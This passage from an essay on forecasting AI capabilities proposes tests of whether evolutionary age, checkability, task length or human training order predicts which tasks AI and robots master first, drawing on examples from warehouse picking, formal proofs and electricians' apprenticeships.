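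Such a test also has to rule out bad hardware. *RoboDojo* (2026), which tested ten policies on 18 real-robot tasks, had people with more than 1,500 hours of practice operate the same robots by remote control. If people succeed where the policies fail, the robot's arms are good enough and the fault is in the software. If people fail too, the task is weak evidence of how hard movement is for AI.

Comparing management with warehouse work would also be informative. Warehouse picking relies on skills that evolved long ago, but a company can record it in bulk and check at once whether the right item is in the box. If robots take over picking while AI still makes poor strategic decisions, data and checkability will have predicted the order better than evolutionary age. The reverse result would favour Erdil, provided the decisions are judged by how the business did and not by how convincingly the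 AI argued for them.

In science, proving a result and choosing what to study are both recent skills in evolutionary terms, so if evolutionary age sets the order, AI should master them at about the same time. A program can check a formal proof, but nobody can quickly judge a choice of research question. If AI mastered proof many years earlier, that would be evidence that checkability sets the order instead.

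Testing whether task length predicts AI success requires tasks that differ only in length. Researchers could repeat the MIT study with office tasks that involve searching through files, waiting for replies and correcting earlier assumptions. If success then fell with length as steeply as it does in METR's software tasks, length would be a useful guide to office work. If the curve stayed flat, the 700-word answers could no longer plausibly explain the flatness.

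Human difficulty is most likely to predict the order in which AI learns tasks when the tasks belong to a single trade. Electricians' training puts tasks in a rough order from the first year to the fourth, and training bodies wrote it down without AI in mind. If robots learn the first-year tasks first, the bottom-up claim will have passed a fair test in the kind of work where it has looked weakest. It will have failed if robots can wire a standard panel before they can pull old cable through a cluttered attic, which apprentices learn earlier.
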